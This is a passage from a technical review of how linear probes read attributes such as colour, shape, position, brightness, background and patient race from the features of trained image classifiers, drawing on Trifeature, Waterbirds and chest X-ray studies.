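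They trained Inception v3 on the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 5,640 images in 47 texture categories. They then calculated 17 quantities from the pixels, 11 for colour (such as the share of orange pixels) and 6 for texture, and fitted linear regressions to predict them from the network's features. The table gives the mean squared error at an early layer on 376 held-out images. "Energy" measures how uniform a texture is, and "correlation" measures how closely neighbouring pixels vary together.

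| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| All labels random | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Correct labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

Graziani and colleagues conclude that training drastically reduces the error. But the errors for random weights are so large that they probably reflect a failed regression. Ignoring the features and always predicting the average would give an error of about 1 if the quantities had a standard deviation of 1, and at most 0.25 for a share between 0 and 1. An error of 200,000 is far larger. A regression without a penalty can produce such errors when some features hardly vary, because it may give them enormous coefficients. With a suitable penalty, the untrained network might have done quite well, as untrained networks did in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

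Of the two trained networks, the one that had memorised random labels had a lower error on cyan and energy than the one trained on correct labels, and a higher error on orange and correlation. During training, $R^2$ was clearly lower with random labels for seven of the 17 quantities, including orange, red and contrast. For nine others there was no notable difference, and the share of white pixels quickly became easy to predict in both networks. So, at least in early layers, simple colours and textures can be linearly decodable in a network trained on labels unrelated to the images.

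This changes with depth. In a further test, the team trained a network with six hidden layers on handwritten digits, varied the share of random labels from none to all, and then predicted the area of each digit from the features. In the first hidden layer, $R^2$ was high whatever the share of random labels, but random labels reduced it more in deeper layers. With correct labels, area is somewhat useful for classification, because a 1 usually has less ink than an 8. With random labels, area has no general relationship to the label, and the deeper layers retain less of it in linear form. This resembles the suppression in Trifeature, where attributes unrelated to the label were also hardest to decode in AlexNet's later layers.

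### Larger networks and real photographs

The NeurIPS meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) called it a good paper but noted that it left two of the reviewers' concerns unaddressed: whether the results transfer to settings such as ImageNet, and the lack of control over each attribute's difficulty. ImageNet has about 140 times as many classes and about 370 times as many training images as the Trifeature tasks.

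The number of classes matters because a single attribute determines the label in Trifeature, but no single attribute can separate the classes of ImageNet. Colour helps tell a lemon from an orange, but shape is more useful for telling a lemon from a school bus. Training on ImageNet probably enhances several attributes at once, and suppression should mostly affect attributes that have little to do with the class, such as the direction an animal faces.

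Studies of face recognition give some support for this. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) followed two large networks as they learned to identify people in photographs. Yaw, the angle by which the head turns left or right, does not help to identify anyone. In one of the networks, the error of a linear regression for yaw rose from 9.40 after 25,000 training steps to 11.65 after 200,000. The error for age barely changed between 50,000 and 200,000 steps (8.06 and 8.11), perhaps because most pictures of a person came from a short period, which makes age a clue to identity. Both networks were first trained on ImageNet, so the study shows a decline during training on faces but has no untrained baseline. *AttriBE* (2026) also found that yaw became much harder to recover during training in networks that recognise people by their bodies, while body mass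 index did not.

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 directions from its final features. Many of these directions respond to recognisable things such as grass, whiskers or watermarks. They then used linear probes to see how early in training each direction became decodable. Simple ones such as colours tended to become decodable first, and those that only the deeper layers made decodable tended to follow later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. By the end of training, the simpler directions also had more influence on the network's answers, though they did not after the first epoch. This agrees with the advantage of easy attributes in Trifeature. But all 10,000 directions come from the finished network, so the method cannot find attributes that training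 had removed.

The order of colour, shape and texture may also depend on the architecture and the task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to classify all three at once through separate outputs. They measured how much of the variance in the features each attribute explained (the reverse $R^2$). Colour explained the most in plain convolutional networks and shape explained the most in ResNets, although colour was still the quickest to learn. When the images had three objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture explained more than shape in both kinds of network.

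Suppression also occurs without class labels. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found severe suppression on Trifeature under contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that trains a network to tell images apart. A network trained in three stages with the paper's own method focused on colour in the first stage, texture in the second and shape in the third.

The experiment on ImageNet-X compares trained and untrained ImageNet classifiers, but its labels are poorly suited to detecting suppression. In the follow-up by Klindt and colleagues, the probe on the untrained network was already within three points of chance on pose and partial view, so accuracy could hardly fall further. A better test would use attributes that are already easy to decode from an untrained network, such as measured colour or object position, and probe the same ImageNet classifier at its starting weights and at several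 points during training.

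## Shape, position and brightness across the layers of a classifier

Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on much simpler tasks than ImageNet classification. Several other studies examined networks trained on ImageNet photographs. One found plenty of shape information just before the last layers, another found that position was easiest to decode near the output, and a third found that brightness information declines from the first layer on. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the studies used different layers, images and measures.

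Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. They fitted linear probes to the activations of a frozen AlexNet and a frozen ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, to classify either the shape or the texture. Shape and texture each have 16 categories, so chance accuracy is 6.25%.

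The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the convolutional layers, which for ResNet-50 means before the final averaging step. The last two columns show how often the networks' own classifications matched the shape or the texture of the same kind of image.

| Network | Probe, shape | Probe, texture | Own answer matches shape | Own answer matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
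| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

In both networks, a probe identifies the shape about four times as often as the network's own output does. In AlexNet, shape is easier to decode than texture, yet the network's output matches the texture more often than the shape.

The probe scores are slightly too high, because they are the best accuracy reached at any point while fitting the probe. The experiment also has no untrained network for comparison. Hermann and Lampinen decoded shape above chance from untrained versions of both architectures, so the scores do not show that the shape information comes from ImageNet training.

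### Decoded but hardly used

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another. They asked people and four ImageNet networks to name the object. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

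A network can do well on ImageNet without much use of overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that combines evidence from small patches but cannot relate distant parts of the image. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with patches of 9 × 9 pixels and 86.4% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This resembles the Trifeature experiments in which either of two attributes was enough to predict the label, and training favoured one of them.

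This preference is not inherent to the architecture. When the team trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each photograph rendered in the style of a random painting, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

However, comparing a probe with the network's own predictions slightly favors the probe, which is trained on the style-transferred images with their correct shape labels, while the classification head was trained on ordinary photographs. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between these images and the head's training data, rather than from a head that does not use shape. Style transfer also defines texture by the features of a convolutional network, which might make these textures unusually easy for other convolutional networks to detect. Still, unfamiliar images alone do not easily explain why the wrong predictions so often match the texture.

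### What an intervention would add

Swapping the texture of an image intervenes on the input and shows which attribute decides the answer. To test whether the shape information that the probe reads is responsible for the 16% of ResNet-50's answers that match the shape, researchers would have to change the features themselves.

At the last layer this takes only arithmetic. If the features move by a vector $d$, the difference between the scores for "cat" and "elephant" changes by

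$$(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{elephant}}) \cdot d.$$

A sensible choice of $d$ is the average feature vector of cat-shaped images minus that of elephant-shaped images, with the same mix of textures in both groups. The researcher can then construct a texture direction in the same way and compare the two effects. If the effect of shape is far smaller, the head makes little use of the shape information in the features.

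The probe's weights can be a poor choice for $d$, because changing the attribute may not move the features in that direction. Suppose a shape signal $s$ and a texture signal $t$ produce two features, $h_1 = s + t$ and $h_2 = t$. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers the shape perfectly, because the subtraction cancels the texture. The head uses only $h_2$. Changing the object's shape changes $h_1$ but not the head's score, so the network doesn't use shape. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the features lowers $h_2$ by 1 and changes the score, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the head relies on shape.

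For earlier layers there is no such shortcut, because the computation between the changed layer and the output is nonlinear. One could instead take the features of a cat-shaped image, replace the part that varies with shape by the corresponding part from an elephant-shaped image, and see whether the prediction changes. The modified features should stay close to those that real images produce, or the later layers may respond to how unusual the features are rather than to the shape they encode.

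### Before and after averaging

Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in the last layers of both networks, through AlexNet's fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's averaging step. They suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

ResNet-50 averages each feature map over its positions before the final layer, which could remove information about where features are. Suppose one feature map responds to wheels and has just four positions. A wheel at the top left gives the values (1, 0, 0, 0) and a wheel at the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Both average to 0.25. The average still reflects the wheel's presence and how strongly the map responded, but not the wheel's position. Shape depends on how parts are arranged, so averaging should hurt it more than texture, which is roughly the same all over a surface.

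Averaging also shrinks the probe's input from 100,352 numbers to 2,048. A larger input can help a probe predict any attribute, so the reduction in size may explain part of the drop. To test this, a researcher could use a random projection to reduce the 100,352 numbers to 2,048 and fit the probe again.

In the ImageNet-X experiment, Reizinger and colleagues probed the 2,048 averaged features of ResNet-50. A low score for "shape" would not rule out that the network represents shape, because the block just before the average might still contain a good deal of information about it.

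In the Trifeature experiments, the narrowing of AlexNet's fully connected layers could have caused a similar drop. The ImageNet version has thousands of units in these layers, yet shape still becomes harder to decode, so narrowing is not the only cause.

*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) correlated shape and category with the features at each layer, using two sets of images in which shape and category are unrelated. Category information independent of shape was highest at the final fully connected layer in every architecture tested.

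### Position, size and pose

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, found that an object's position becomes easier to read with depth, although it might seem the most obvious thing for a classifier to discard, since it doesn't affect the object's category. The ventral stream is a series of brain areas that supports object recognition, running from V1, the first of them to receive the signal from the eyes, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

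They rendered 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, including animals, cars, chairs and faces, and placed them on photographs. They randomized each object's position, size and pose, and chose the photographs at random so that the background would give no clue to the category. *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation* (Yamins, 2017) reports 640 images with little variation, 2,560 with a medium amount and 2,560 with a lot. The team showed the images to macaques while recording from about 300 sites in V4 and IT.

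Hong and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers and regressions to the recordings, the pixels, and a simple model of V1. They predicted the category and properties unrelated to it, such as position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio. IT gave better predictions than the earlier areas for every one of these properties.

They repeated the analysis on a convolutional network trained only to name categories in ImageNet photographs. Yamins describes removing the test images' categories from the training set, so the network was not trained on these kinds of object. Its top hidden layer gave the best predictions on every task, including position. The predictions also improved during training, although the training labels did not include position.

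This differs from dSprites, where the pixels alone were enough to predict horizontal position. The shapes in dSprites are always white on black, while an object in a photograph can be lighter or darker than its background. Take a row of three pixels, each with brightness 0 or 1, and give them the weights 1, 2 and 3. For a bright one-pixel object on a dark background, the weighted sum is the object's column number $c$. For a dark object on a bright background, the sum is $6 - c$, which decreases as the object moves right. If both kinds of image are equally common, the sum is uncorrelated with position.

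A layer whose maps respond to object parts, regardless of brightness and background, makes the photograph much more like a dSprites image. Position is then again close to a weighted sum, as long as the layer still has its maps. Training on categories plausibly produces such maps, which would explain why position became easier to read even though the task did not require it. This would also explain why Hermann and Lampinen saw the opposite. Their images each show a single shape, and the attributes could already be decoded quite well from an untrained network, so training had less room to improve decoding and more room to worsen it.

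Averaging the maps does not necessarily remove all information about position. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, trained ResNets to output an object's position, distance or rotation, and the standard ResNet averages its maps before the output. A map's average can depend on position if the map responds more strongly near one side of the image than the other, for example because the empty border around the image affects filters near the edge. But training on class labels does not directly encourage the network to develop such maps.

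The study by Xie and colleagues also gives a reason to expect some position information in ordinary classifiers. They generated up to 100 million images of 548 object models in 117 categories and trained the same architecture on them to predict different things. Networks trained on category and networks trained on spatial properties had very similar features until the last few layers, where those trained on rotation differed most from the rest. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images. This measure mostly reflects the directions in which features vary most, so two networks could score high and still differ on an attribute that accounts for little of the variance.

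Xie and colleagues trace part of the similarity to the training images. When a property that the network did not have to predict varied in the training set, the network learned to represent it better rather than becoming invariant to it. This is compatible with the suppression in Trifeature, because Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Xie and colleagues compared networks whose training images varied more or less. A property could become harder to decode during training and still be easier to decode than if it had never varied.

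### Small changes that a probe can read

Late layers also respond less to position than early ones, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hong and colleagues. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) mentions both results. It cites a finding that, compared with the first layer, features in a network's second-to-last layer changed relatively little with an object's position, size and orientation. It also notes that object classifiers carry about as much information on position and orientation as inferotemporal (IT) neurons do.

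Both can be true because a probe's accuracy does not depend on the size of a change alone. It also depends on how much everything else varies in the same direction. Suppose that moving an object from left to right shifts the first layer's features by 10 units along some direction, and that differences in object and background cause normal variation along it with a standard deviation of 20. A threshold halfway between the two positions is then right with probability

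$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{10}{2 \times 20}\right) \approx 60\%.$$

In a late layer, the same movement may shift the features by only 1 unit, but along a direction in which variation from everything else has a standard deviation of 0.5. The accuracy is then $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. Position is much easier to read from the late layer, even though the layer's response to it is only a tenth as large.

### Brightness in single units

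The most detailed layer-by-layer evidence on brightness and contrast comes from *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022), which compared a convolutional network with the visual cortex of rats. Earlier recordings had shown that single neurons contain progressively less information about both from V1 to higher areas, and the team wanted to know whether a classifier also discards this information.

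The study used trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. It recorded the activations of 250 randomly chosen units from each layer on 1,500 ImageNet validation images. As a measure of brightness, it also calculated each unit's luminosity, defined as the average pixel value in the part of the image that can affect the unit.

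They did not fit a probe. They estimated the mutual information between the luminosity $X$ and the unit's activation $Y$, after sorting both into 20 bins, and divided it by the entropy of the luminosity:

$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}.$$

A unit's score is the share of the uncertainty about luminosity that knowing its activation removes. If luminosity has four equally likely levels and the activation only distinguishes the upper two from the lower two, the score is 0.5. A layer's score is the average over its units.

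Muratore and colleagues present the scores as curves, one for each property:

| Property | In the trained network | Compared with the untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | Falls with every layer | Large loss in the very first layer |
| Contrast | Peaks at the third convolutional layer | Higher at first, lower at the end |
| Orientation of the main edge | Peaks at the fifth | No such peak without training; lower at the end |
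| Category | Low for half the depth, then rises steeply | No trend without training |

The first layer loses luminosity information because many trained filters are edge detectors, whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel. For example, a filter with weights (1, 0, −1) gives the same output when every pixel under it gets brighter by the same amount. Random weights on a small patch usually do not cancel, but Muratore and colleagues point out that they average out over larger areas, which is why luminosity information also falls gradually in the untrained network.

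To find out whether the later losses come from training or from depth, they built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. In these networks, information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer. So the loss of contrast information in the trained network comes from its trained layers, not from depth alone. The result for orientation was less clear, because information about it dropped after the fifth layer even when the later layers were random, though not as far as in the fully trained network.

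This is good evidence that training changes what single units respond to. It is weaker evidence that the network has discarded brightness, since a linear probe combines many units. Suppose each of $k$ units has a correlation $r$ with brightness, and the rest of its activity is independent of the other units. The best weighted sum then has

$$R^2 = \frac{k r^2}{k r^2 + 1 - r^2}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, one unit accounts for 1% of the variance in brightness, 250 units together for 72%, and the 4,096 units of a fully connected layer in VGG-16 for 98%. Real units share much of their activity, so combining them would add less, but the average per unit can still be close to zero in a layer from which brightness is easy to decode. The average is also low when only a few units are informative. For example, if only four of the 64 filters in the first layer respond to brightness, a probe can decode it from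 those four despite the low average.

Mutual information can also be high where a linear probe fails. For example, a unit that responds strongly to both very dark and very bright patches carries information about brightness, but its activation may be uncorrelated with brightness.

No layer can add information about the image, but the score can rise from one layer to the next, as it does for contrast and category, because information that was spread over many units can become concentrated in single ones. The team checked this for category by fitting linear classifiers for ten ImageNet classes to groups of 100 units. The classifiers' accuracy rose along with the information per unit in the second half of the convolutional layers. The team did not fit such classifiers for luminosity or contrast.

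The meaning of luminosity also changes with depth, from the brightness of a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the first layer to the brightness of the whole image in the last layers. A falling curve therefore doesn't track one attribute through the network. A useful comparison with ImageNet-X would require predicting the mean brightness of the whole image linearly from every layer.

### Identity against everything else

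Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *The Relative Coding Strength of Object Identity and Nonidentity Features*, measured how strongly human brain areas and each layer of 14 convolutional networks represent an object's identity relative to its position and size and to the image's overall statistics and spatial frequencies (roughly, how fine its detail is). Representation of the features other than identity grew from the early to the middle layers of the networks and shrank in the later ones, whereas in the brain it declined along the ventral stream.

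The rise and fall resembles the curves for contrast and orientation in VGG-16. The late decline need not contradict the finding of Hong and colleagues that the top hidden layer was best for position, because a relative measure can fall while decoding improves. Suppose a change of object moves the features by 10 units in a middle layer and 40 in a late one, while a change of position moves them by 5 and 10. If the other variation stays the same, position is easier to decode in the late layer, even though its effect has dropped from half that of identity to a quarter.

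*Limits to visual representational correspondence*, by the same two researchers, reports that object representations in the same 14 networks become less tolerant of changes such as size and position from lower to higher layers, whereas those in the human brain become more tolerant from lower to higher areas. The researchers suggest that a network may group all pictures of an object under one label without preserving the relationships between objects when the objects change.

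If so, moving a chair and moving a car may shift the features in different directions, and a linear probe for position needs one direction that works for both. With thousands of features, the probe could also learn a separate correction for each object in its training set, and then fail on objects outside that set. Splitting the images by object rather than at random would reveal this failure, as splitting by class would in the ImageNet-X test.

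*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* measures invariance and factorisation separately. Invariance to lighting, for example, is high if changing the lighting moves the features little compared with changing the rest of the scene. Factorisation is the share of the variance caused by a change that lies outside the directions in which other changes move the features. If a change of pose causes a variance of 4 in the features, and 1 of this lies in directions that lighting, background and viewpoint also affect, then pose is 75% factorised.

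The study started from 100 rendered scenes and changed the object's pose, the background, the lighting or the camera's viewpoint, ten times each. It compared the last layers of many trained networks, some supervised and some self-supervised, with an untrained ResNet-50. Factorisation was higher after training for all four attributes. Invariance usually rose for background and lighting and fell for pose and viewpoint.

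For pose and viewpoint, both changes should help a probe, because the features respond more and in more separate directions. This agrees with the results of Hong and colleagues. For lighting, the two changes have opposite effects. The features respond less to it, as in VGG-16, but the remaining response is easier to tell apart from everything else. In the follow-up by Klindt and colleagues, the untrained network did better on "darker", which suggests that the weaker response can outweigh the better separation, but that label is a poor measure of brightness. Fitting a linear regression for measured brightness to each layer of a trained and an untrained ResNet-50, with the same number of inputs throughout, would show which effect is larger in that network.

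## Birds on the wrong background and patient race in chest X-rays

Researchers know the main confounds in an artificial set of bird pictures and in chest X-rays, and can balance them directly, which is not possible for ImageNet photographs. The confound in the bird pictures is the background. For the X-rays, hospital records give each patient's age, sex, race and diagnoses.

### How Waterbirds pairs birds with backgrounds

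Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (oceans or lakes) or land (forests) (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues list the number of images for each combination of bird type and background (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022).

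| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the training images. Balancing the labels would not change this, because the background matches the bird type for 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on each background. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this only because they made the images themselves.

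The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that uses only the background scores 0% because it misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background.

### Refitting the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

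They then discarded the classification head, froze the rest of the network and computed its 2,048 features for each validation image. They kept all 133 images from each of the two smallest groups and drew 133 from each of the others, for a total of 532 images jointly balanced over bird type and background. They fitted a logistic regression to the features of these images, with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeated the draw and the fit ten times and averaged the weights. The averaged weights form a linear probe for bird type, which they used as the new head.

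Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The average fell because the background is a useful clue when 95% of the birds match it. An idealised case shows how large this effect can be. Let the two types of bird be equally common, let the features reveal the background exactly, and let them reveal the bird through one noisy quantity that gives an accuracy of $\Phi(\delta)$ on its own. The best classifier for the training proportions shifts its log odds by $\log(0.95/0.05) = \log 19$ towards the bird that matches the background. Its accuracy is then

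$$\Phi\!\left(\delta + \frac{\log 19}{2\delta}\right) \text{ on matching images and } \Phi\!\left(\delta - \frac{\log 19}{2\delta}\right) \text{ on mismatched ones.}$$

With $\delta = 1.55$, the bird alone gives 94% accuracy. The classifier scores 99.4% on matching images, 73% on mismatched ones and 98% on average, which is close to what Kirichenko and colleagues measured before refitting the head. A classifier can therefore do badly on mismatched birds even if its features contain plenty of information about them.

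The same features also contain information about the background. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to classify bird type, then fitted a probe for the background, and this probe had a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. The bird and background probes both used images balanced jointly across the two attributes, so their scores are good evidence that each attribute is linearly decodable.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task by training a network to classify the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the normal test pictures and 93.1% on the same backgrounds without birds. This network relied on the bird as a shortcut, so backgrounds are not simply easier for classifiers.

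### What the network already had from ImageNet

Most of the linearly readable information about bird type in these results came from ImageNet rather than from the confounded training set. An ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% with a refitted head, which is not very surprising because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting the head raised it to only 53.9%.

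Training on confounded images contributed more on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, than on Waterbirds. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the confound, since blond men make up only 1% of the training set. With a refitted head, worst-group accuracy was 73.1% for the ImageNet network without further training and 85.0% for a network trained on CelebA from random weights. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference between CelebA and Waterbirds, since CelebA has 162,770 training images and Waterbirds has 4,795.

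A third experiment used no ImageNet training. Kirichenko and colleagues put a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image and an object that is harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label. When the two halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A balanced probe on its features still separated coats from dresses well, but a probe on the features of a network trained only on the digits, with no clothing images, also scored 92.1%. So in this extreme case, the probe's success is not evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing.

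When the digit and object halves matched in at most 99% of the training images, probes did better on the network trained on both halves than on the one trained only on digits. Kirichenko and colleagues present this as an addition to Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can suppress a useful attribute. They accept that suppression is possible but consider many practical cases milder. The few mismatched images probably make the difference, because relying on the digit gives the wrong answer on them and the network can reduce the loss further only by using the object.

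### Same features, different heads

Waterbirds also allows a direct comparison between networks that use the background to different degrees. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they refitted both heads on balanced data, the scores were 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. The bird was about equally decodable from the two networks, and their original answers differed mostly because the heads weighted the features differently.

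The decodability of the confound changed less predictably. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks as they learned to classify hair colour. On Waterbirds, further training had no consistent effect on how well the background could be decoded. The suppression seen with artificial images therefore also occurs with photographs, but not consistently.

Refitting the head has limits when the features are biased towards one attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the full 1,000-class head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' restyled version of ImageNet. The share of answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on those images. Either the averaged features contain too little shape information for a linear head, or that information takes a different form in the test images.

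### Removing the background from the features

Some features in a pretrained network depend more on the bird than on the background, but deleting individual features does not remove the background. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tested this with an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds. A linear classifier fitted to the unbalanced training set had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. They then ranked the network's 2,048 features by how much each depended on pixels inside the bird's outline compared with pixels outside it. Keeping only the 100 most bird-related features raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%.

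A change of coordinates worked better. They trained a linear map that splits the feature vector into one part that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and a remainder, while keeping the first two as independent as possible. The four groups were equally common in the training data. A classifier on the bird part scored 78.7% in the worst group, or 81.7% when restricted to the 20 directions with the most variance. A classifier fitted to the original features of images with balanced backgrounds scored 82.9%, which they treat as an upper bound.

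That bound is below the 88.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the same kind of network. Darbinyan and colleagues did not penalize the weights, and they balanced the background but not the type of bird, so waterbirds were still the rarer class. Both choices could lower worst-group accuracy.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies the method to medical images, a harder test. It finds that the method can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the refitted classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

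### Reading race from a disease classifier

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. It also showed that race can be predicted from the features of networks trained only to detect disease. This raised the concern that such networks use race in their diagnoses.

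Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with better comparisons in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert, a collection of 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients. They then froze the network and fitted a new last layer to predict whether patients had described themselves as White, Asian or Black. They did the same with three other networks: one trained to detect disease using only scans of White patients, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and one with random weights. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from the other two, where chance is 0.5.

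| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet classification | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first three rows are almost identical, although the ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays and the network trained on White patients had no differences between racial groups to learn from. The main network's AUC of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that training it to detect disease made race easier to decode. Much of the signal is available even with random weights. Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict race along with disease and sex, and its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher, so the scans contain far more information about race than a linear probe can recover from the disease features.

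Some of the 0.78 could also come from age. Black patients in CheXpert are on average 56 years old and White patients 64, with a standard deviation of 17 years in both groups. If ages are roughly normally distributed, a probe that reads age perfectly and nothing else can tell these two groups apart with an AUC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{8}{17\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.63.$$

AUC does not depend on how common each group is, so it needs no label balancing, but a confound such as age can still raise it. Glocker and colleagues balanced age when they evaluated disease detection but do not report doing so for the race probe. Age could help the probes on all four networks, so it is unlikely to explain why the first three rows agree. But it makes the scores a poor measure of how much information the features contain about race itself.

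### The same test on retinal photographs

A much larger set of probes gave similar results. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, used 140,000 retinal photographs from 68,000 people. They trained a separate Inception v3 for each of 93 variables, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They then fitted linear regressions for all 93 variables from 19 layers of every network, about 164,000 in total.

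A probe's performance depended more on the variable it predicted than on the variable the network was trained on. Probes could easily predict age, and whether the image showed a left or right eye, from almost any of the networks. Height was easier to predict from networks trained on sex or blood testosterone than from the network trained on height. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, which may partly explain why they were so similar, and the study did not compare them with an untrained network.

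Blumer and colleagues also checked for confounds by predicting each target from the network's single output value instead of its features. If a network trained on age makes blood pressure decodable only because older people have higher blood pressure, age alone should predict it just as well as the features do. It did about as well for systolic blood pressure, but in most cases the features were much better. The same check could be applied to "darker" in ImageNet-X by predicting it from the classifier's 1,000 class scores.

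### Resampling the X-ray test set

Glocker and colleagues also used balancing to test whether disease detection works equally well for each racial group. They set one threshold for all patients so that 20% of those without a given label would wrongly receive it. For the label "no finding", such an error means the network missed a disease. The error rates differed between groups in both CheXpert and a second collection, MIMIC-CXR.

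They then drew test images with replacement until the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease.

| Dataset and label | Group | False positives, original test set | False positives, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | Black | 23% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Black | 25% | 21% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Asian | 17% | 19% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Black | 16% | 18% |
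| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Black | 15% | 16% |

For "no finding", most of the difference disappeared after resampling. Differences in age alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a network wrongly labels 30% of younger patients and 15% of older ones as "no finding", whatever their race. A group that is half young then has an error rate of 22.5%, and a group that is 30% young has one of 19.5%. Giving both groups the same mix of ages removes the gap without changing the network. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), differences remained after resampling, and in CheXpert the network was also less accurate for Black patients overall.

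The resampled results look more precise than they are. Among Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% interval for the share of "no finding" scans correctly identified shrank from 80–88% to 80–82%, although the test set still has only 312 such scans.

### Whether the diagnosis uses race

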